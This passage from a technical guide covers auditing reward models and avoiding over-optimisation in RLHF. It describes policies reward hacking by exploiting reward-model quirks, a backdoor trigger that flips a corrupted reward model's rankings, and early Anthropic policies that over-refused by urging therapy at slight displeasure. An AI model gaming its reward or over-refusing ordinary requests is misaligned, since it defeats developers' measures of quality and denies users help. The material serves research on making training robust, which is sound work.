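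Finally, Wu tested best-of-n. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The clean reward model's score served as the gold reward. Selecting with the clean model raised the gold reward by 0.335. With half the labels swapped, the gain was effectively zero, yet the corrupted model's own score kept rising as n grew. The highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32, whatever the scores measure, so a rising reward curve is not evidence of better responses.

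Accuracy revealed corruption at 50% but missed it between 10% and 30%. A statistical comparison with a known-clean model detected 10% corruption 64% of the time and 20% corruption every time, but developers rarely have such a model. A test set with carefully checked labels is the nearest substitute. Wu's gold reward came from a reward model rather than from people, and the experiment involved no reinforcement learning.

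### Accuracy by type of prompt

An audit can start by splitting accuracy by type of prompt. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averages 84.1% on Malik and colleagues' benchmark, RewardBench 2. It picks the right response 98.4% of the time when the wrong ones are off topic, but only 66.3% of the time when the prompt contains a precise constraint, such as avoiding the letter u. If a reward model fails on one type of prompt, the developer should leave those prompts out of policy training, use another reward for them, or collect more comparisons.

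The test responses, like the test prompts, need to match those the reward model will score during training. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on different mixtures of a policy's own responses and responses from a public dataset, labeled by a stronger reward model. The reward model trained only on the dataset correctly ranked 76.2% of the dataset's pairs but 58.7% of the policy's. The one trained only on the policy's responses correctly ranked 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. Testing on the dataset alone would have favored the reward model that was worse at judging this policy's responses.

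### Rewordings that keep the meaning

The next check is whether the model still ranks responses correctly after changes that shouldn't matter. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, applied 28 such changes to pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and measured how far accuracy fell for ten leading reward models. The changes included adding spaces around punctuation, introducing typos, paraphrasing the text and renaming variables in code.

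All ten reward models were brittle, and some changes pushed accuracy below chance. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every wrong one puts it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%, so the format had accounted for some of the original accuracy. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one that was originally most accurate lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes.

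A failure here means that the score depends partly on how a response is written, and training can push the policy towards the favoured form. It also means that the model's benchmark score may owe something to quirks of the benchmark. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by paraphrasing each training response and penalising any difference between the two scores. If s is the labeller's rating and ỹ the paraphrase, the loss is

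$$\big(r(x,y)-s\big)^2+\alpha\,\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde y)\big)^2$$

with α set to 10. Suppose the labeller's rating is 3 and the reward model gives the response 3.1 and its paraphrase 2.6. The first term is 0.01 and the second is 2.5, so nearly all the pressure is towards scoring the two wordings alike.

| Type of prompt | Standard, original pairs | Standard, changed pairs | With paraphrase penalty, original pairs | With paraphrase penalty, changed pairs |
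|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty helped the reward model handle changes that were nothing like paraphrases, but it reduced accuracy on the original pairs. On safety prompts it also reduced accuracy on the changed pairs, possibly because the training data contained no explicit safety examples. When reward models trained with and without the penalty each selected the best of 64 responses, a language model judge rated the penalised model's selection better in up to 59% of cases.

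### Prompts that should reverse the ranking

A reward model that ignored the prompt could pass many rewording tests. Shen, Chen and colleagues built a benchmark called Contrast Instructions to catch this (*The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF*, 2024). It pairs prompts that look alike but need different answers. For example, the reward model should score "Random Access Memory" above "Read-Only Memory" when the question is what RAM stands for, and below it when the question is about ROM.

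The team ran two tests on reward models built from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. The models picked the right response for a prompt 53.6% of the time and the right prompt for a response 49.4% of the time. The researchers, voting in groups of three on 100 examples, scored about 82% on both tests.

The second result is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because it compares scores for different prompts, which have no common zero point. The first test compares scores within one prompt, so its 53.6% is a real failure. An auditor can avoid comparing across prompts by scoring both responses under each prompt and checking that the ranking reverses.

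Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the problem. The same reward models averaged 75.6% on their usual test sets, and that figure hardly changed when the researchers improved the contrast results. A model that fails the contrast test has learned to recognize how a good answer sounds, but not whether it answers the question.

The failure can carry over to the policy. Shen and colleagues trained one policy against a standard reward model and another against a reward model also trained on contrast examples, then asked people to compare their answers to 500 technical questions. People preferred the contrast-trained model's policy 42.2% of the time and the standard model's policy 31.1%. The preferred policy's answers were more useful, but not noticeably more factual. These models were small by today's standards, and newer ones may do much better.

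### Separating a weakness from chance

An auditor who tries enough perturbations will find some that lower the scores by luck. Testing 26 reward models on ten perturbations takes 260 tests, and at the usual 5% threshold about 13 would look significant even if no perturbation had any effect. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, ran an audit of this size with a procedure designed to limit false alarms:

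- For each pair, calculate the probability that the reward model gives to the preferred response, before and after the perturbation, and take the difference.
- Divide the average difference by its standard deviation to get an effect size.
- Flip the sign of each difference at random, and repeat this many times. If the perturbation does nothing, a fall is as likely as a rise, so the real result should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is (c+1)/(B+1), where B is the number of shuffles and c is the number that gave a result at least as extreme as the real one.
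- Adjust the significance thresholds across all the tests to control the share of false alarms among the reported failures.

Suppose the probability falls by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The effect size is 0.2 regardless of how many pairs the auditor tests. With 25 pairs, the average fall is only one standard error from zero, which could easily be chance. With 400 pairs, it is four standard errors from zero. The reward model fails the test only if the fall is both statistically significant and larger than a tolerance the auditor sets in advance.

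According to the paper's text, 21 of the 26 reward models failed under both changes to the prompt and changes to the responses. In its table for chat prompts, 15 models had significant falls under both kinds of change, and 22 had them under at least one. Replacing words with synonyms and translating the responses did the most harm. Results were much better on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

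A reward model can fail here without reversing its ranking. The probability it assigns to the right response might fall from 0.95 to 0.85, which leaves that response ahead by a smaller gap. Some of the fall may be reasonable, since a user who writes in English has less reason to care which of two translated answers is better.

Zang and colleagues also trained two policies against each of five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, one on clean data and one on perturbed data, and GPT-4o compared the two. The rank correlation between measured risk and the perturbed policy's win rate was −0.88. The audit therefore predicted how much a policy would suffer from perturbed training data, not how good the policy would be. Choosing reward models from the two extremes also tends to produce a stronger correlation than a typical sample would.

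### Warning signs inside the reward model

All of these tests use only scores. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a way to detect unstable rankings from a reward model's internal numbers. These are hard to interpret directly because each number helps represent many things. The researchers therefore used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the numbers into a much longer list in which most entries are zero and each entry ideally stands for one recognisable feature.

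The team collected pairs that four reward models ranked correctly, then searched automatically for rewordings that kept the meaning but flipped the ranking. A small classifier learned to tell the flipped pairs from the originals by comparing sparse features of the two responses. On paraphrases of Anthropic's harmlessness data, it was right 92% to 95% of the time, compared with 51% to 56% for a classifier that used raw activations. The sparse features also exposed most cases in which a hidden trigger reversed the ranking of a deliberately corrupted reward model. That matters to anyone who downloads a reward model from a public site.

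If the classifier flags a pair, the developer shouldn't trust the reward model's ranking and can send the pair to a labeller. Correcting the score automatically is harder. On the same paraphrases, the more adaptive of two correction methods restored the right ranking in only 20% to 65% of flipped pairs, depending on the reward model.

The classifier also has to be trained on examples of each kind of failure. The rewordings came from a search designed to cause flips, so the results don't establish how well the classifier would find instability that arises on its own during training.

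### Benchmarks

Published benchmarks let a developer compare reward models without collecting new labels. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six areas. Most are questions that real users asked a chatbot and that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the areas, the reward model must pick the one right response out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

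The sixth area, called Ties, contains questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Every right answer should score higher than every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the spread among the right ones. Training can magnify even a small preference for "red" over "green". At β = 0.1, a lead of 0.3 points multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" by 20.

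| Reward model or judge | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit, Qwen 72B | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as an LLM judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |

These were among the best results that Malik and colleagues published, and the first was the highest. Scores from different sources aren't always comparable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives the same Skywork model 87.0, and gives a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model 83.0 where Malik and colleagues reported 75.5. Different averaging methods may explain most of the gap. Malik and colleagues weight the six areas equally, but weighting every prompt equally would make their figures about 89 and 82. A lead of a few points means little unless the same people ran both tests in the same way.

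A reward model that does well on a general benchmark may not do well on a specialist subject. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on Chinese law, using 1,331 pairs of responses to tasks ranging from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Claude Opus 4.7, used as an LLM judge, scored highest at 86.9%, where guessing would score 50%. The Llama-based Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 scored 70.9%, while a Qwen-based version that trails it on RewardBench 2 scored 78.1%. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* differs from RewardBench 2 in language as well as subject, so the reversal may have as much to do with Chinese as with law.

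A language model or a set of rules first scored the responses against rubrics, and the team kept only pairs where a person agreed with the result. This removes doubtful labels, but it may also favour judges that score responses in a similar way to that model or those rules.

Huang and colleagues trained a conventional reward model on 39,000 legal pairs. It scored 73.0%, while the same 8-billion-parameter language model scored 75.7% as a judge with no training. Supplying a reference answer helped more, raising the untrained judge's score to 82.3% and Claude Opus 4.7's to 91.8%.

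### Whether a good score predicts a good policy

Benchmark scores predict best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and task performance. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 on legal tasks, based on ten models and 50 questions from each of two test sets. The top three models finished within 0.3 points of one another.

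When Malik and colleagues used reward models for reinforcement learning with PPO, however, a model's benchmark score poorly predicted the quality of the resulting policy, as did its scores on other benchmarks. They conclude that a developer should copy the recipe behind a top reward model rather than simply download the model.

Razin and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. It makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score is above the average for that prompt, so if the policy's likely responses all score nearly the same, the policy has almost nothing to learn from.

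Suppose a policy is equally likely to give two responses. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the pair correctly, but the first pushes the policy 40 times as hard. Razin and colleagues proved that the time T needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$T \ge C\,V^{-1/3}$$

where V is the average variance of the scores over the starting policy's responses to each prompt, and C depends on the KL penalty and the language model, among other things. In the example, the variances are 0.16 and 0.0001, so the minimum time is nearly 12 times as long for the second reward model.

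The researchers put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them, because multiplying every score by a constant would raise the variance. A reward model's usefulness depends on how well it separates the responses this policy is likely to write, relative to the full range of its scores. The same reward model can therefore suit one policy and not another.

An experiment tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy by comparing five learned reward models with a version of the gold reward that kept every ranking but squeezed the scores together. The squeezed version was perfectly accurate, yet it improved the policy much more slowly. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned reward models even beat training on the gold reward itself.

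After one pass, the improvement in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation is not a good reason to prefer inaccurate reward models, because it comes from only six models, one of them built to be accurate and slow. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because an inaccurate reward model reaches the point of over-optimisation sooner. In a second experiment with public reward models, training against the one with the highest variance raised that model's own score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for the gold reward to rise accordingly.

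Other researchers have looked for better predictors. *R-Align* (2026) reports that accuracy only weakly predicted the results of RLHF with generative reward models, which can pick the right response for a bad reason. A measure that also checked the reasoning, calculated on the HelpSteer3 dataset, had a 0.95 correlation with the policies' performance. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks, though its own team made the comparison.

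A developer can measure the variance of the reward scores before training, using little compute, by drawing perhaps 16 responses to each prompt from the starting policy and scoring them. If the scores for a prompt barely differ, either the responses are equally good or the reward model fails to distinguish them. People can determine which by comparing a sample of those responses, and their labels provide the on-policy data needed if the reward model has to be refitted.

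## Training the policy and deciding when to stop

A reward model that passed every test can still fail in training, because the policy may produce responses unlike any in the tests. The reward model's score doesn't show when this happens, so researchers also track a gold reward, which they treat as the true measure of quality, to see when the policy stops improving.

### How the gold reward rises and falls

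Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human labellers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The team fitted smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to these labels. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and recorded the gold reward as optimisation proceeded.

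The gold reward rose, levelled off and fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. Two formulas described the gain in gold reward in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence (in nats) between the optimised policy and its starting point.

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines how fast errors reduce them. Each method has its own values of a and b. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and that formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right at the start, because its slope there is infinite.

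For best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain is d(1 − 0.2d). Its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5 (6.25 nats), where the gain peaks at 1.25. At d = 5 (25 nats), the gain is zero, so the responses are no better than the starting model's.

The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 64 this is about 3.2 nats, so d, its square root, is 1.78 and the gain is 1.15, which is 92% of the peak. Reaching the peak would take about 1,400 responses per prompt, and losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion. With a weaker reward model, both points come at much smaller n. If b is 0.5, the gain peaks at about n = 6 and vanishes by about n = 150.

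For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = exp(a/b). It therefore reaches zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak, whatever the constants, compared with four times for best-of-n. Gao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A KL limit found with best-of-n therefore can't be used to set a safe limit for PPO.

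For quality to fall, the reward model's errors must get worse as responses move away from the comparison data, as they do when the model has learned that longer is better and the policy starts writing very long responses. Random error alone can't explain the fall. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 4 points above average is then expected to be 2 points above average in true quality. Half of the gain in score is noise, but selecting for high scores still raises quality.

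### What moves the peak

Larger reward models delayed the decline in gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, one value of a fit every reward-model size, while b shrank steadily as the models grew. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence.

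The KL penalty was less useful than its reputation suggests, because increasing it had the same effect as stopping training earlier. Across different penalties, the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings. If the penalty only slows the policy down, the developer still has to choose how far to let it move.

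That choice ought to depend on how much data the reward model has seen, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons can cover at most 2M responses, and only a fraction p of these are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that no policy within a KL budget K can gain more than

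$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The square root appears because the best of N normal draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. Once K exceeds log M, where M is the number of comparisons, moving the policy further can't raise the achievable gain. Doubling the comparisons raises the largest useful K by only about 0.7 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly doubling n. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the achievable gain by about 40%.

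To test the formula, the team used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and fitted small reward models to between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward followed √log M closely, with an R² of 0.992 in the main test. Plain log M did almost as well, at 0.990, so the experiment is stronger evidence against much faster growth than for the exact curve. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the gain from adding data may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. The team selected or reweighted existing responses instead of training a policy, so the budget in nats still needs calibrating for PPO.

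Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold reward. Correcting for length during training changed the curve but did not stop the decline.

Generative reward models show the same rise and fall. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov studied them in creative writing (*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, 2026). Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit users' votes for stories. They trained smaller judges to match its verdicts, some reasoning before they chose and others giving only the answer. Each smaller judge then chose the better story from pairs written by the current policy, and they trained the policy on those choices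 with an online form of DPO.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on held-out pairs at every size, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak. Between peak and finish, policies trained with answer-only judges lost an average of 60 points on the Elo scale, a rating based on wins and losses, and those trained with reasoning judges lost an average of 130. In one experiment, a policy trained with a reasoning judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained with the version of that judge that had not been fine-tuned finished higher, at 542.

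The gold judge was an answer-only model from the same family, which may have biased the result. When the researchers asked a different language model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the story from answer-only training in 42 of 80 pairs, which is too close to an even split to show a preference. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference.

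The timing of the peaks matters more for a team planning a run, because a number of steps that was safe in a pilot with a small policy may be far too many for a large one. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded run ended at about step 460. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who located the peak by KL divergence rather than training step.

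### Two reward models from separate halves of the data

A developer with no gold reward can get a partial substitute by splitting the comparisons. Bai and colleagues fitted a separate reward model to each half of Anthropic's data, trained policies against one, and used the other only to score the results. Both scores should rise if the policy has improved, but the second may not if the policy is exploiting a quirk of the first reward model.

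The two reward models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one. The team ran the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that larger reward models were more robust. Policies trained against small reward models eventually got low scores from a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

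A gap between the two reward models' scores is a good reason to suspect over-optimisation, but agreement is weaker evidence of success. Both halves of the data came from the same labellers and the same kinds of prompts, so both models may reward the same shortcut, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge. The test also leaves less data for the training reward model, because a team that uses it during a real run has to keep the second half out permanently. If the team refitted the model on all the data, the check would no longer be independent.

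### When the KL penalty gives no protection

The KL penalty rests on the idea that a policy close to its starting point can't do much harm. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that this fails if scoring errors have heavy tails, meaning that the chance of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Huge errors are then rare, but still common enough for a policy to exploit while staying close to its starting point.

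Suppose a policy gives its usual responses except in a small share α of cases, when it gives a response that scores above some huge value t. If the starting model produces such responses with probability q, the policy's KL divergence from it is roughly α log(α/q). Setting α = 10/t keeps the increase in the average score at 10 points or more. The table compares a heavy tail, where q is 1/t³, with a light one, where q is e⁻ᵗ.

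| Extreme score t | Share of responses α | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain its 10 points with almost no KL divergence from the starting model by making the extreme responses more extreme and less frequent. If those scores are errors, users get what the starting model would have given them, apart from occasional nonsense, even though the average score has risen by 10 points. With the light tail, the divergence needed for the same gain never falls much below 10 nats.

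The available evidence suggests that real reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, but its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The team also searched for strings with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring string they found 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from its starting point and gain less than 0.03 points.

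That is reassuring, but only about two reward models and one search method. It also concerns scores, whereas the theorem concerns errors, which nobody can observe without knowing the true quality. Light tails don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that optimisation keeps improving quality when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. They give an example in which a reward model scores very good and very bad responses correctly but makes large, unbiased errors on middling ones. The highest scores then go to middling responses that the model overrates, so selecting for high scores yields average quality.

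### Ensembles

An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) fitted five reward models to the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. The first takes the mean. The second takes the lowest score, so a response does well only if every model scores it highly. The third takes the mean and subtracts λ times the variance between the models' scores, which penalises disagreement. The table applies all three methods to three invented responses, with λ = 0.5.

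| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Fools one member | 1, 1, 1, 1, 7 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |
| Fools every member | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Averaging the ensemble's scores ranks the response that only one reward model overrates above the sound answer, but the two cautious rules do not. No rule for combining the scores detects the response that every model overrates.

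The calculation assumes that the five scores have a common zero, which Bradley–Terry models don't provide. If one member scores every response to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, the lowest score will nearly always be that member's, and the ensemble will act like a single reward model. Subtracting each member's average score over a sample of responses to the same prompt fixes this.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design with small open models, and in some runs reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They tested three ways of combining scores from several reward models: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and lowering the mean when the models disagreed. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses, only the mean led to over-optimisation, and only when labels were noisy. All three methods gave a higher final gold reward than a single reward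 model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not remove it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 removed it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which restricted the policy considerably. The ensemble therefore allowed more optimisation before training had to stop.

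Five copies of a reward model fitted to the same labels are likely to share many mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) compared ensembles whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members were also pretrained separately. The separately pretrained ensembles generalised better, and both kinds beat a single reward model. But some forms of reward hacking survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical account of this limit, in which adding members removes independent errors but the policy converges on whatever their average score rewards, including any bias they share.

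Ensembles also require extra memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points this out and proposes a lighter estimate of uncertainty from a single reward model. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* reduces the overhead by giving one language model several scoring heads, each of which outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The main estimate for each response is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation. The training objective is a weighted mix of performance under that estimate and performance under the head that gives the lowest reward.

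The mix is needed because using the lowest score alone can make a policy bland. If one ensemble member wrongly gives detailed answers low scores, that is enough to discourage the policy from producing them. The same work argues that scoring a good response too low does less damage over a long training run than scoring a bad one too high, so some caution is justified despite its drawbacks. It reports better results than standard RLHF on most of the benchmarks tested.

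### Averaging weights

WARM, a method from 2024, fine-tunes several copies of one pretrained model with different settings, then averages their parameters into a single reward model. The copies need a common starting point because averaging produces a working network only if their parameters stay close enough together. Averaging tends to preserve features that all the copies learned and weaken quirks that only one copy learned.

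Scoring a response with the weight-averaged model takes no more compute than with a single reward model, whereas a five-member ensemble has to score every response five times. But the developer no longer has separate scores to compare, so they can't take the lowest score or the variance, or use disagreement to decide which responses to send to a labeller. The averaged models also share a starting point, so they lack the separate pretraining that helped Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles, and averaging doesn't reliably remove the errors they have in common.

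### Bounded and reshaped rewards

A developer can limit the reward for high scores without changing the reward model. One way is to subtract the score of a fixed reference response to the same prompt from the response's score, then apply the logistic function to the difference. The reward is then the predicted probability that people would prefer the response to the reference, so it can't exceed 1.

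A response 3 points ahead of the reference gets a reshaped reward of 0.95, and one 10 points ahead gets 0.99995. Without reshaping, the 7 extra points would multiply the second response's odds relative to the first by about 10³⁰ under the KL-penalised objective with β = 0.1. With reshaping, they multiply those odds by 1.6. The policy therefore gains little by raising a score that is already high, which is where reward models tend to be least reliable.

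Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the reward prevents the heavy-tail failure altogether, but that a stock-trading agent with clipped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. For a chatbot, an upper bound does little harm if answers only need to be clearly better than the reference, but a lower bound gives a dangerous answer much the same reward as a poor one. Bai and colleagues say there is no good reason to use the raw score as the reward. They suspect that penalising bad behaviour more heavily would improve the worst responses, but they did not try it.

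Reshaping the reward never changes which of two responses to a prompt ranks higher. If the reward model scores flattery above a correction, the reshaped reward does too, and fixing that requires debiasing the reward model. Flattening the top of the scale also shrinks the reward differences that the policy learns from, so training slows as responses improve.

### Optimising for the worst plausible reward

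An ensemble guards against the mistakes that its members happen to make. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, guard against every mistake of a certain size. They assume that the learned reward has a correlation of ρ with the true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and nothing more. The policy then maximises its result under the worst true reward consistent with that. If scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the starting policy, the guaranteed improvement is

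$$\rho\,\bar r-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\bar r^{\,2}}$$

Here r̄ is the optimised policy's average score. The χ² divergence is the squared relative change in how often each action occurs, averaged over the starting policy's behaviour. The first term is the improvement that the correlation supports, and the second is the most that an adversary could subtract from it.

Applied to best-of-n, with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8, the formula gives these results in standard deviations of the true reward:

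| | Average score | χ² | Gain if errors are ordinary noise | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 1.03 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Best of 64 | 2.34 | 31.3 | 1.9 | −1.2 |

Picking from four responses is safe even in the worst case. Picking from 64 responses more than doubles the expected gain but isn't guaranteed to be safe, because a reward model with this correlation could still be badly wrong about the top 2% of responses.

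The paper reports better worst-case rewards in five test environments than an earlier method that penalises a similar divergence. The developer has to supply the correlation, which is unknown without the true reward but could be estimated from fresh human ratings of the starting policy's responses. The guarantee also doesn't cover behaviour that the starting policy never shows, for which the true reward could be arbitrarily bad. Requiring the guarantee may also mean giving up most of a real improvement, as best-of-64 shows.

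### Reward models that follow the policy

The remedies described so far leave the reward model fixed while the policy changes. Collecting new comparisons can update the reward model, but this is slow. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method that updates it at every training step without new labels. R2M gives the reward model the policy's hidden states (the internal numbers the policy computes while processing a response) as an extra input. For each update, it takes the highest- and lowest-scored responses to each prompt, treats the higher-scored one as preferred, and refits the small part of the reward model that combines the inputs and produces the score.

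The team reports that adding R2M to a standard training algorithm raised the policy's win rate by 5.2% to 8.0% on AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark scored by a language model, and by 6.3% on a summarisation task. The extra computation was minimal.

R2M's weakness is that it takes its preferences from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model already scores a padded response highest, R2M records it as the winner and trains on it. The update can keep the reward model's scoring steady as the policy's style changes, but it can't correct the reward model's errors. A second term in the loss widens the gaps between scores, which would strengthen a mistaken preference. A developer using R2M still needs judgements from outside the loop to know whether the responses are improving.

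### Signs that it is time to stop

The most direct check is to save snapshots of the policy during training and have people compare them. Bai and colleagues did this and found that their models improved a great deal, but not by the amounts the reward model predicted. Human comparisons are too slow to run at every step, so teams need quicker checks in between.

| Sign | How to watch it | What it can miss |
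|---|---|---|
| A second reward model stops agreeing | Score the same responses with one fitted to separate data, ideally from a different pretrained model | Errors that both share |
| Scores leave the familiar range | Compare them with the scores of responses in the comparison data | Errors inside that range |
| The policy has moved too far | Set a KL limit from earlier runs with the same training method and reward model | Harm that needs little movement |
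| Responses grow alike | Count repeated openings and lines, and track length | Varied responses that are wrong |
| Other abilities decline | Rerun tests with checkable answers | Problems in open-ended writing |

The second sign appeared in Anthropic's early policies, whose harmlessness scores had climbed to the upper end of the range in the comparison data while their helpfulness scores were still in the normal range. The policies had learned to give the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, such as advising users to seek therapy when they expressed slight displeasure. Plotting scores separately for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts revealed a problem that a single average would have hidden. The team partly fixed it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

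Repetition can appear before the gold reward falls. In one setting that Raychev and colleagues examined, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line when the gold judge rated the policy highest. The judge compared only two stories at a time, so its ratings couldn't reflect that thousands of them began alike. Someone reading twenty responses in a row would have seen the repetition immediately.

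A team can set a rule for the human check before training starts. For instance, labellers might compare the newest snapshot with the best one so far on 400 new prompts at each interval, and training would stop if the newest won less than half the comparisons twice in a row. With 400 comparisons, chance typically shifts the win rate by 2.5 percentage points. If two successive snapshots each have a true win rate of 45%, the rule stops training about 95% of the time. If their true win rate is 55%, it almost never does. If they are only as good as the best so far, it stops training a quarter of the time, which does little harm.

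The stopping point doesn't have to be exact, because the curves are fairly flat near the top. On Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, a policy that stops at half the peak's KL divergence keeps 95% of the peak gain, and one that stops at twice the peak's KL divergence keeps 92%. For best-of-n, the figures are 91% and 83%. In both cases, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late by the same factor, and it also leaves the policy closer to responses that people have compared.

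The team should then release the best snapshot, which may not be the last. Choosing the highest of many noisy results overstates how good that snapshot is, so the team should compare it with the starting model once more, using prompts and labellers that played no part in the choice.

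## Using ratings from people who use the product

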